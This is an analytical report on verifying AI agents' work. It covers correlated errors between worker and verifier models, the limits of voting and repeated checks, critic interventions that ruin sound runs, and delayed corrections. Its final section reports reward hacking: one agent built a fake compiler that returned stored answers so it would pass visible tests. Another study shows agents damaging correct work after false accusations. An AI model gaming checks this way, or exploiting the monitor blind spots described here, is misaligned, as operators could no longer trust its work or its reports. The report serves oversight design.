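The operator needs the conditional miss rate, which is the probability that the verifier passes wrong work. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor substitute. If 95 percent of segments are correct, a verifier that approves everything is 95 percent accurate but misses every error.

Suppose the worker gets 5 percent of segments wrong and the verifier misjudges 5 percent of segments. If their errors are independent, both err on 0.25 percent of segments, so the verifier catches 95 percent of the worker's errors. If joint errors are six times as likely, both err on 1.5 percent of segments. The verifier then misses 30 percent of the worker's errors and catches 70 percent, although it still judges 95 percent of segments correctly.

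When worker and verifier have the same error rate p, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the general formula is

conditional miss rate = p + ρ × (1 − p)

A sixfold excess of joint errors at p = 5 percent corresponds to a correlation of only 0.26.

The same problem arises in human reliability analysis, which estimates how often operators of plants such as nuclear reactors make mistakes. If one person sets a valve and another checks it, and the checker trusts the operator, multiplying their error rates gives far too low a figure for the chance that both err. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for nuclear plants therefore defines five levels of dependence between two tasks. Each level has a formula for the chance N′ of failing the second task after a failure on the first, where N is the chance of failing the second task if the two are independent. The formulas match the one above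 with ρ set to 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 and 1.

| Dependence | N′ | N′ when N is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 5% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 10% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 19% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 53% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% |

A miss rate of 30 percent falls between the rates for moderate and high dependence. The next table shows its effect on the twenty-step run with a check every five steps. As before, each check covers only its own segment, and none rejects correct work.

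| Conditional miss rate | Expected cost | Runs that end wrong | Cost per correct run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.2 | 0% | 36.2 |
| 5% | 35.7 | 6% | 37.8 |
| 30% | 33.3 | 29% | 46.6 |

Checking more often barely helps, because each error still gets only one check. If the verifier misses 30 percent of errors, 27 percent of runs end wrong with a check after every step, and 31 percent with a check after every ten. Checking is worthwhile once a wrong result is as bad as wasting about 36 steps of work, compared with 25 for a perfect verifier.

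### What worker and verifier share

A verifier built from the same model as the worker shares its training, so both will treat a fact the model learned wrongly as correct. They usually share the task description too, and both may misread an ambiguous phrase in the same way. If the verifier reads the worker's reasoning, the argument that convinced the worker may also convince the verifier. They may also rely on the same evidence, such as the worker's own summary of a file.

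Language models also tend to favour text like their own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) cites two findings from 2024. GPT-4 could recognise its own writing, and this ability was linked to a preference for it. Models give higher scores to text they find predictable, which includes their own.

Before agents were common, researchers had noticed that models were weak at reviewing their own work. Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model's accuracy falls when it revises its answers in the same conversation without outside feedback. That same year, Kamoi and colleagues traced such failures to difficulty finding the error, before any attempt to fix it.

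### Programs and models that fail together

In the 1980s, software engineers tested whether separately written programs fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a majority vote decides each output. In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a missile-launch decision program from the same specification, without contact. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes this to shared readings of an ambiguous specification, common designs and similar reasoning.

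In 1985, a year before the experiment appeared, Eckhardt and Lee had shown in theory that programs can fail together without any contact between their authors. It is enough that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the chance of an error on a given item, and p its average over all items. Two attempts that are independent on each item both fail with probability E[θ²], so

conditional miss rate = E[θ²] / E[θ] = p + Var(θ) / p

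Suppose the worker and the verifier each err 30 percent of the time on the same sixth of the segments and never on the rest. Each then errs 5 percent of the time overall, but the verifier misses 30 percent of the worker's errors.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with programs written by agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and kept the 48 programs that passed 200 tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. The same few bugs recurred across agents and languages, and many came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

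Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 349 models in one collection and 71 in another answered multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time in the first collection and 60 percent in the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 13 and 33 percent of the time. Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points in the first collection and 2 in the second. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different developers.

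A different company name doesn't guarantee a different model. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

These figures describe which wrong answers two models choose when both err, but they don't measure how often both err. They matter most for a verifier that solves the task itself and compares answers, because it passes a wrong answer only if it reaches the same one. If it errs on 30 percent of the tasks the worker gets wrong, and matches the worker's answer in 60 percent of those cases, it misses 18 percent of the worker's errors.

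*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often models err on the same items. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. On average, a model erred on 32 percent of the items, and the correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula above, a model errs on about 59 percent of the items that another model gets wrong. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

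*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on copies of a single model. It used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Five models read the opening rounds of 250 games and inferred which of two conventions each player used to interpret hints. Three copies of the same model were all wrong about a player 3.5 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

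Beaumaster and Schrater estimate that differences in how hard players are to read would, alone, produce joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. The remaining excess is specific to each model and is largest for the most accurate one, Claude Opus 5.5.

Higher accuracy therefore helped less than it seems. On players who had received a hint, and so had given some evidence of their convention, the error rate was 32 percent for GPT-5.4-mini and 11 percent for Opus 5.5. But when one copy misread such a player, the other three all misread the player too 41 percent of the time for GPT-5.4-mini and 78 percent for Opus 5.5. If one Opus copy had checked another by repeating the inference, it would have missed at least 78 percent of the errors. A verifier that examines finished work may do better, since recognising a mistake can be easier than avoiding it.

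Kohli attributes only 7 percent of his panel's shortfall in accuracy to shared difficulty. This seems to conflict with Beaumaster and Schrater because he measures difficulty by how much people disagree about an item, while they infer it from the models' own errors. An item that is easy for people and hard for every model counts as difficult only by their measure. The verifier misses the error however difficulty is measured, and their measure suggests that a different model often will too.

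### Frontier models as judges of agent runs

Rahman and colleagues asked six frontier models to read the runs in TRAVERSE, decide whether each contained a mistake, and point to the first one. The best judge found the exact step in 26.8 percent of the faulty software runs and 32.3 percent of the faulty terminal runs. Accepting answers within three steps of the mistake raised the best results to 49 and 54 percent. A rollback based on these judgements would often return the agent to a state that already contains the mistake.

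Judging only whether a run contains a mistake is easier. The team reports an F1 score of up to 88 percent on terminal runs, but three quarters of those runs contained a mistake, so a judge that rejected every run would score 86 percent. The table shows misses and false alarms separately, calculated from the published precision and recall and the number of runs with and without a mistake.

| Judge | Missed faulty runs, software | Rejected correct runs, software | Missed faulty runs, terminal | Rejected correct runs, terminal |
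|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 55% | 2% | 80% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 26% | 54% | 16% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29% | 48% | 3% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34% | 39% | 8% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38% | 34% | 7% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68% | 17% | 8% | 51% |

On software runs, the judges that miss the fewest errors reject about half of the correct work. If GPT-5.5 had the same error rates on the worked example's five-step segments as on software runs, the run would cost 72 instead of 36, and 36 percent of runs would end wrong. With Claude Opus 4.6's rates, the run would cost 35, but 58 percent of runs would end wrong, compared with 64 percent without any checks. These figures are likely too pessimistic, because short segments are probably easier to judge than whole runs.

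The runs came from many models, and the published rates don't separate judges reading their own model's work from judges reading another's. The rates show that a frontier model can miss many errors even when most of the runs came from other models. Scout, a small verifier the team trained on labelled runs, located mistakes better than these judges.

### What repeated checks can and can't catch

Running an unreliable verifier several times helps if its misses are random from run to run, but repeated runs won't catch errors in the verifier's blind spot, the errors it accepts every time.

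Suppose the conditional miss rate is 30 percent and 25 points of it are a blind spot. The verifier then misses one in fifteen of the remaining errors by chance, and k checks all miss an error with probability

0.25 + 0.75 × (1/15)^k

The last column of the table assumes that each check rejects 3.7 percent of correct segments, as in the earlier example with 95 percent accuracy. It also assumes that these false alarms are independent and that a segment is rejected if any check rejects it.

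| Checks | Errors missed, independent misses | Errors missed, 25-point blind spot | Correct segments rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 4% |
| 2 | 9% | 25.3% | 7% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 25.0% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 25.0% | 17% |

If the verifier has a blind spot, a second check catches less than five percentage points more of the errors, and later checks add only cost and false alarms. An operator can distinguish a blind spot from independent misses by collecting real agent errors that something other than the verifier later exposed, then running the verifier twice on each. Among the errors missed the first time, the second check misses 30 percent if the misses are independent and 84 percent with the blind spot.

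A standard summary is the effective number of checks. If k judgements are equally noisy and every pair has correlation ρ, their average is as reliable as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent judgements. However large k becomes, this number can't exceed 1/ρ. Kohli's nine judges, with a correlation of 0.39, are worth 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judges to check product labels for online shops, the correlation was 0.36 and the panel was also worth about 2.6.

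According to *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), the formula gives an exact ratio of variances only when the judges' errors vary equally. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) recommends estimating the correlation separately on correct and on incorrect work. Otherwise an accurate judge seems highly correlated with itself just because it accepts most correct work and rejects most wrong work.

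The formula also describes averages, while an operator who rejects work after a single objection cares about the chance that every check misses. In the blind-spot example, two checks' misses have a correlation of 0.78, so the effective number of checks can't exceed 1.3. Raising the miss rate of 0.3 to the power 1.3 gives a 21 percent chance that every check misses, but the true chance can't fall below 25 percent. Beaumaster and Schrater avoid this error by calculating how many independent readers would all be wrong as often as the copies are. Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini are equivalent to 1.64 independent readers, and three copies of Opus 5.5 to 1.11. Running Opus 5.5 at its highest reasoning effort used 13 times as many tokens and barely changed the figure, to 1.10.

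Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured a floor of this kind directly. Fifteen small and medium-sized open models answered estimation questions hundreds of times each, about 2.5 million answers in all. They split each error, measured in powers of ten, into the model's average error on the question and the scatter of the single answer around it. If μ is the model's overall bias, A the variance of its average errors across questions and B the variance of the scatter, the mean of N answers has an expected squared error of

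μ² + A + B/N

Averaging repeated answers shrinks only the last term. The scatter was independent between answers, so averaging could reduce it, but A made up about 91 percent of the variance. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7 percent. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, changed the error by at most about 1 percent.

### Does voting across many calls solve the problem?

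In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) describe a system that splits a task into small actions, has several calls attempt each one, groups the matching answers and picks from the largest group. They assume that errors in different calls are independent because the calls use different random seeds and temperatures. Under that assumption, if each call errs 5 percent of the time, a majority of five calls errs 0.12 percent of the time, and a majority of thirteen about once in a million. The title refers to a manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million.

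They also consider correlated errors. With probability ρ all calls share the same outcome, which is wrong with probability p, and otherwise they are independent. If P is the error rate of independent voting, the system's error rate is

ρ × p + (1 − ρ) × P

From this they conclude that a system with eleven calls can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 and still meet the standard. The conclusion rests on an algebraic mistake. Setting the expression equal to the target t and solving for ρ gives

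ρ = (t − P) / (p − P)

but they use (p − t) / (p − P), which is 1 minus the right answer. With thirteen calls, the highest tolerable correlation is about 0.00005. With eleven there is none, because even independent calls would produce 5.8 errors per million.

Patel and colleagues measured correlations of 0.42 between calls to one model, 0.18 with varied temperature and about 0.08 between models from different developers. Their own formula then gives these error rates:

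| Correlation | Five calls | Thirteen calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 0.0001% |
| 0.08 | 0.51% | 0.40% |
| 0.18 | 1.0% | 0.90% |
| 0.42 | 2.2% | 2.1% |

The formula is pessimistic because it assumes that correlated calls always fail together. If the chance of error instead varies smoothly from action to action (a beta-binomial model) with the same correlation of 0.08, thirteen calls err about 0.2 percent of the time, still more than 500 times the target.

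The paper nevertheless reports 3.4 defects per million in three business applications, a rate that would take about a million labelled actions to measure directly. Another of its results also casts doubt on whether its errors were independent. About 11 percent of votes were contested, but if five calls each erred independently 5 percent of the time, two or more would be wrong in only 2.3 percent of votes. Errors may have clustered on hard actions, or the system may have grouped differently worded correct answers separately.

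Voting is still useful. With a correlation of 0.08, five calls cut the error rate from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent. Another eight calls add almost nothing, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct an error that all the agents share.

### What the operator can make different

The easiest change is to give the verifier a fresh context. Khullar and colleagues had models write patches for real software issues and then rate each patch's correctness from 0 to 10. When the patch appeared in a new conversation, the ratings separated working from failing patches almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in the turn after writing it, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one response. The models inflated their ratings mostly for patches that didn't work.

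The bias appeared when the patch was in one of the model's own turns in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had just written the patch. Merely telling the model that it had written the patch made little difference. The bias was weak or absent with fixed examples from elsewhere, so a developer who tests a self-checking agent on such examples will overestimate how well it checks its own work.

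Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found a much smaller benefit from a fresh context. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each during separate sessions. Its F1 score was 27.1 percent when it reviewed the work in the original conversation and 28.6 percent when it reviewed in a fresh one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. This fits Khullar and colleagues' result, because the reviewer hadn't made the planted errors in the original conversation. Planted errors are also a weak test of blind spots, since the model knew they were wrong when it planted them.

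In Song's experiment, adding a different model helped more than adding a second copy of the same one. One fresh copy found 56 of the 150 errors, and two copies together found 64. Pairing one copy with GPT-5.4 raised the total to 85, which still left 65 of the 94 errors the first copy had missed. But GPT-5.4 found 64 by itself, and two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, so part of the gain may come from a better reviewer. Song is the sole author, couldn't verify some records of the same-model reviews, and used an automatic matcher that nobody audited.

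Other studies also found that using a different model removes only part of the overlap in errors. In *SynthAVE*, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. If those values held for a worker and a verifier that each err 5 percent of the time, the verifier would miss 55 percent of the worker's errors within a family and 37 percent across families. In Hanabi, three different Claude models were all wrong about a hinted player 7.5 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for three copies of Opus 5.5, even though the models in the mixed team were less accurate individually.

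Adding weaker models to a good judge can also make the results worse. Kohli's panel did worse than its best member on two of three datasets and matched it on the third, and no mixture in Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments beat the most accurate model. A different model also raises false alarms of its own. About 9 percent of the false alarms in Song's cross-model reviews came from the reviewer's own training, mostly because it flagged a real feature or tool as nonexistent.

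Giving the verifier different evidence removes errors that a second model would share with the first. Beaumaster and Schrater found a parallel among human forecasters. People with the same training were no more likely to err together than people with different training, but pairs on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, erred together 15 percent more often. The forecasters may not have been assigned to teams at random, so this evidence is only suggestive. It is a reason to have an agent's verifier open the original files and repeat the searches before it sees the worker's summary.

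An executable test differs most from the worker, because a persuasive explanation can't change its result. It misses an error when none of its inputs trigger that error. Ron and colleagues' programs had all passed 200 random tests, yet they failed on an average of 387 inputs per million. A program that fails at that rate passes 200 random tests 93 percent of the time and 10,000 random tests 2 percent of the time. The chance of missing the fault keeps falling toward zero as tests are added, because each new input is another chance to trigger it.

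How much the verifier misses depends on who decides the correct output. Ron and colleagues compared every program with a reference version that they had tested separately. An agent that misreads the task may write the same mistake into its own tests, so its program passes them. A majority vote among three agent-written programs, which needs no reference, cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been below one per million.

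A less accurate second check can help more than a more accurate one if its misses overlap less with those of the first check. Suppose the first verifier misses 30 percent of errors, and repeating it can't bring that below 25 percent because it misses some errors every time. If the operator adds a crude test that misses 80 percent of all errors, independently of the verifier, the two together miss only 24 percent.

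## How does a check change what the agent does next?

When a factory wrongly rejects a good part, it loses a fixed sum, and the next machine works as before. In the twenty-step run, a false alarm has likewise meant only redoing work so far. But the operator usually adds the verifier's objection to the record the model uses to choose its next action.

The effect of a check on the agent's next action varies widely. In *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025), verifiers comment on web agents' work in progress. One agent, told of an oversight, went back, sorted its search results properly and picked the right item. Another received an accurate objection but couldn't act on it. In another run, the agent gave a correct answer, but the verifier rejected it because the agent hadn't searched for the product. The agent searched and gave the same answer, and the verifier rejected it again because the agent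 hadn't opened the product's page.

That agent kept its correct answer, but an agent that trusts the verifier may abandon sound work. An agent may also change its next action but keep the mistaken belief behind it, as the agents did when they replanned in Wang and colleagues' failed runs. And if an agent knows what the check tests, it may produce work that passes without doing the task.

### Rescued runs and ruined runs

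In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) weigh useful corrections against damage to sound work. Their interventions are warnings or rollbacks that follow a verdict. Suppose an operator runs the same N tasks twice, once without interventions and once with them. Let p be the baseline failure rate, the share of tasks that fail without interventions. The recovery rate r is the share of those failed tasks that succeed with interventions. The disruption rate d is the share of the tasks that succeed without interventions that then fail with them.

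Interventions then rescue N × p × r tasks and ruin N × (1 − p) × d, so

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

This is positive when p × r > (1 − p) × d, which rearranges to

p > d / (r + d)

If an intervention is as likely to ruin a run that would have succeeded as to rescue one that would have failed, it helps only an agent that fails more than half the time. If it is three times as likely to ruin a run as to rescue one, the agent has to fail more than three quarters of the time. Intervening on an error that the agent would have repaired anyway can't rescue the run, which would have succeeded without help, but it can ruin it.

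### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Vasudev and colleagues tested this with a critic, a small language model that reads an unfinished run and predicts whether it will fail. They trained it on 7,636 steps from agents' runs, each labelled with its run's final outcome. On tasks it had not seen, the critic's AUROC was 0.94, close to a perfect ranking.

When the critic put the chance of failure above 60 percent, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again (rollback), or let the action stand and appended a warning that it might lead to failure. The warning didn't explain what was wrong. Each run allowed at most 15 actions and three interventions. The team tried both methods with the critic's raw probabilities and with probabilities adjusted to match observed failure rates, for four variants in total.

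Three agents attempted 100 HotPotQA questions, which need facts from several documents; 30 GAIA tasks, which involve web searches and files; and 202 household tasks in ALFWorld. The table gives each agent's success rate without interventions and the change, in percentage points, under the best and worst of the four variants.

| Benchmark | Agent | Success without interventions | Best variant | Worst variant |
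|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | −2.3 | −7.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 0.0 | −3.6 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | −25.5 | −29.3 |
| GAIA | Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | −4.4 | −10.0 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | −3.3 | −11.1 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | −30.0 | −34.5 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-8B | 5.8% | +2.8 | +1.1 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | +1.1 | −1.3 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | +0.5 | −0.8 |

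MiniMax's losses are far too large to be due to chance, but most of the other changes are small. The team estimates that the experiment could reliably detect changes of about 5 points on HotPotQA, 12 on GAIA and 4 on ALFWorld. None of the GAIA changes for Qwen or GLM reaches 12 points. The gain of 2.8 points has a p-value of 0.014, but multiplying by four for the four variants tried raises it to 0.056.

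The formula's main test was a pilot with Qwen3-8B on 50 ALFWorld tasks, where the failure rate (p) was 0.89, the share of failing runs rescued (r) was 0.12, and the share of succeeding runs ruined (d) was 0.56. The failure rate is above the threshold of 0.56 / 0.68 = 0.82, so interventions should help. The formula gives a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or 4.5 percentage points, and the pilot's measured gain was 4.7. The two differ only by rounding, because the formula restates the counts it comes from. The published rates are consistent with 150 runs, with 16 of 134 failing runs rescued and 9 of 16 succeeding runs ruined.

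The pilot correctly predicted the direction of the effect on the full set of 202 tasks, but rollback gained only 1.1 to 2.1 points. The disruption rate is also very uncertain because it is based on 16 runs. The true rate could reasonably be between 33 and 77 percent, which would put the threshold between 73 and 87 percent.

Vasudev and colleagues also say that interventions rescued more runs than they ruined in every ALFWorld case without a loss, which they write as d/r < 1. This is true of the counts, with 16 runs rescued and 9 ruined, but d and r are rates, and d/r is 4.7 in the pilot. They advise operators to avoid interventions when d/r exceeds 1, a rule that would have rejected the pilot's intervention even though it helped. Operators should compare p with d / (r + d) instead.

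The paper's separate tally of recoveries and disruptions is inconsistent with the losses in the table. For MiniMax, it lists 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions in 690 runs, which would leave the success rate almost unchanged. For GLM, it implies a gain of 14 points. The changes in success rate are therefore safer to rely on than the recovery and disruption rates the paper uses to explain them.

### Why did the interventions do so much harm?

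The critic interrupted sound runs despite its high AUROC. In one set of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen3-8B answered 58 correctly without the critic, yet 78 runs received three or more interventions. These must have included at least 36 of the 58 questions it could answer alone. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found with similar predictors that much of a high AUROC can come from recognising hard tasks.

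Interventions ruined 11 of the 58 successful runs and rescued 7 of the 42 failing ones, so d was 19 percent and r was 17 percent. At those rates, interventions help only if more than 53 percent of runs would otherwise fail. Only 42 percent did, so the agent's success rate fell four points, from 58 to 54 percent.

Some of that apparent disruption may be ordinary variation between runs. The team calculated that always choosing the better of two finished runs would raise Qwen's success rate from 57 to 68 percent. If both were ordinary runs, the second succeeds where the first failed on 11 tasks in 100, and it should fail where the first succeeded on about as many. Interventions ruined no more runs than that. A pilot can separate disruption from ordinary variation by also running the agent twice without a critic and comparing the results.

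This variation alone can't explain MiniMax's collapse. The share of its HotPotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3 to 46.1 percent. An intervention typically made the agent abandon its answer and start a search, which triggered another intervention, and the cycle repeated until the agent ran out of actions. In an example with Qwen, the agent immediately identified which star of the television series *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, but after three interventions it finished without an answer.

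The team attributes every ruined run to interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer, and recommends leaving the agent alone until the third step. This advice suits HotPotQA, where a model can often answer from memory, but not ALFWorld. When the system could intervene only late in ALFWorld runs, the appended warning no longer improved Qwen's success rate, and rollback left it 1.5 points below the baseline.

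Changing the critic's alarm threshold didn't help much, since every setting from 0.4 to 0.9 left Qwen 3 to 14 points below its HotPotQA baseline. In one comparison, the critic lowered the score by 6 points, and random interventions at the same rate lowered it by 8. The team concludes that the agent's reaction matters more than the critic's accuracy. An equally good explanation is that the critic's alarms were barely better than random within a run, so the experiment doesn't show how a verifier with few false alarms would perform.

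They calculated the gain under perfect prediction, where the system would intervene only in runs that would otherwise fail, so d would be zero and the gain would be p × r. For the three agents on HotPotQA, the gains were 7.7, 4.7 and 4.0 points, so r was between 11 and 18 percent. More than four in five of the failing runs would still fail. This limit is low, but the interventions told the agent only that something might be wrong.

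More detailed text helped only one agent. When the agent's own model wrote an explanation of each warning, Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7 to 54.0 percent, still below its baseline of 57 percent, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7 to 24.7 percent. The model that wrote the explanations had also done the work, so it probably missed many of the same problems both times.

Vasudev and colleagues suggest running the agent more than once and choosing among the finished runs, which can't disrupt a run in progress. Perfect choices between two runs would have gained 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points on HotPotQA, but nobody had a way to choose perfectly. A language model that saw only the answers picked the right one 51.7 percent of the time, about chance. When one of two runs had succeeded, the critic chose it on 7 of 11 tasks for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen. Running the agent twice also doubles the work.

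### Showing verdicts to the agent in the twenty-step run

Suppose that in the twenty-step run the verifier catches every error but raises a false alarm on 10 percent of sound work. The operator passes each objection to the agent and lets it continue without a rollback. If a false alarm makes the agent ruin its sound work half the time, each check has a 0.10 × 0.50 = 5 percent chance of turning a sound run bad, the same as each step. With a check after every step, only 13 percent of runs would get through all twenty steps and twenty checks without a new error, compared with 36 percent without checks.

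The table applies the formula to this case. Without checks, p is 64 percent. With k checks, d is 1 − 0.95^k, assuming nothing later undoes the damage. The last column gives the recovery rate at which the checks save as many runs as they break.

| Steps between checks | Number of checks | Alarms at the first check that are false | Sound runs ruined | Recovery rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
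| 1 | 20 | 66% | 64% | 36% |
| 2 | 10 | 48% | 40% | 22% |
| 5 | 4 | 25% | 19% | 10% |
| 10 | 2 | 13% | 10% | 5% |
| 20 | 1 | 5% | 5% | 3% |

Frequent checks do badly here partly because most of their alarms are false. After a single step, only 5 percent of the work is wrong, so a 10 percent false-alarm rate produces about twice as many false alarms as true ones. The threshold also applies to a single alarm if p is the chance that the flagged work is wrong and r and d refer to that alarm alone. With d at 50 percent, feedback after the first step would have to fix 95 percent of the flagged errors to break even, compared with only 17 percent after five steps.

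The operator can contain most of this damage with rollback. If the agent redoes every rejected segment from the last saved state and never sees the objection, false alarms only waste work, and the run costs 40.2 instead of 36.2, as before. If the agent reads the objection and half of the false alarms spoil the next attempt, the cost rises only to 41.8, because the verifier catches the spoiled attempt and the agent starts again. Rollback in *The Intervention Paradox* had no such protection, because it undid only one action and the run ended after 15 actions whether or not the agent had recovered. Even so, rollback scored about three points higher than the appended warning on HotPotQA, averaged over the three agents.

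False alarms also add up over a run. If four independent checks each have a 10 percent false-alarm rate, 34 percent of sound runs will trigger at least one false alarm. According to *E-valuator* (2025), verifiers' scores do not guarantee any particular error rate for decisions based on them. The paper proposes using successive scores as evidence in a statistical test, so that the operator can limit the probability of flagging a successful run.

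### Do stronger agents hold on to correct work?

The agents in *The Intervention Paradox* were weaker than today's best models, but *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) gives little reason to expect better models to recognise a false alarm. It tested 14 recent models in Claude Code, a coding agent, by accusing them of causing a later failure after their work had reached a verified correct state. The workspace still held the record of why the work was correct, but the agent could not access the facts that would settle the accusation. The right response was to keep the work and ask for the missing evidence.

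The false accusations led agents to damage correct work in up to 60.06 percent of runs. Stronger models often did this after finding evidence that supported the work. The test is hard by design, because no local check could refute the accusation. Still, the result suggests that the 50 percent in the worked example is possible for current agents, at least when the objection is confident and the agent can't test it.

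Repeated self-review can have a similar effect. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models judged their own answers and revised the ones they thought were wrong. Over several rounds, they flagged more of the wrong answers but recognised fewer of the right ones. They broke a larger share of the initially correct answers (d in the formula) than they fixed of the initially wrong ones (r), so this kind of review raises accuracy only if more than half of the answers are wrong at the start.

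### Corrections that arrive late

A verifier sometimes runs while the agent keeps working, so its verdict is about an earlier version of the work. For example, an agent may estimate a quantity too high and then lower it. If the verifier's objection to the old figure arrives after that, the agent may lower the estimate again and end up too low.

Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, models this for a group of agents that discuss a question and receive corrections. Each agent's belief is a number, and its error is the distance from the truth. The equations separate into independent parts, each of which follows

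e(t+1) = a × e(t) − β × e(t − δ)

Here e(t) is the error in round t. The share of the error that remains after agents move towards one another's views is a, β is the strength of the correction, and δ is the number of rounds by which the correction lags. When a is close to 1, the errors die out only if β is below

2 × sin(π / (4δ + 2))

This limit is 1 for a delay of one round, 0.62 for two and 0.28 for five. For example, suppose a correction removes half of the measured error, with a = 1 and a starting error of 1. Without delay, the error halves every round. With a delay of five rounds, the correction is still responding to old errors long after the error has reached zero. The error falls to −2.25, then rises to about +4.6, and the swings continue to grow.

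The equation describes agents well only if they respond to corrections in proportion to an old error. Itkin tested six open language models on eight numerical questions, but a program outside the models calculated each correction from the known answer, and the prompt told the agents to follow it. With a delay of five rounds, the estimates overshot the correct answer in 58 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the model, compared with 0 to 4 percent without delay. The experiment shows that agents can carry out a delayed correction rule and overshoot as a result, but not that an ordinary verifier's comments follow such a rule.

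Itkin has since narrowed his claims. In the June version, *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026), he said that the experiments confirmed the predicted oscillations and that factual questions eliminated them. In the September revision, he reports an indexing error, so the delays he had labelled one and six rounds were zero and five. He also withdraws the conclusion about factual questions.

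A new study compared the same two delays using 400 factual questions and a language model as verifier. The results did not establish whether delay made the agents' answers more or less variable, mostly because the agents often declined to answer. Nobody has yet tested the model on an agent that carries out a long task with ordinary checks. Until someone does, an operator can avoid the obvious danger with little effort by recording which version of the work each verdict concerns and discarding verdicts on work that has since changed.

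### Work that passes the check without doing the task

Unlike a machine on a production line, an agent can often learn what the inspector measures. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see and run tests of individual features. Hidden tests combined the same features in ways that the written specification required. The difference between the two pass rates shows how far the visible tests overstate the quality of the work.

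Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests. For Claude Code, the hidden pass rate was 43 to 48 points lower than the visible one. The gap grew with task size. Among the runs with the largest gaps, it widened by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Deliberate cheating was rare, but one agent built a fake compiler that returned stored answers instead of translating code into a form the machine can run. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program around the agent kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests, so it discarded a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Choosing among finished runs, which Vasudev and colleagues prefer to intervention, has the same weakness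 if the choice relies on a check that the agent could see.

More often, the agent built each feature separately and never made them work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden results reward hacking, meaning that the agent pursues the measure instead of the goal. *Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't, by itself, evidence of this. The agent may be unable to do the harder part. Either way, the operator is left with incorrect work that passed the check.

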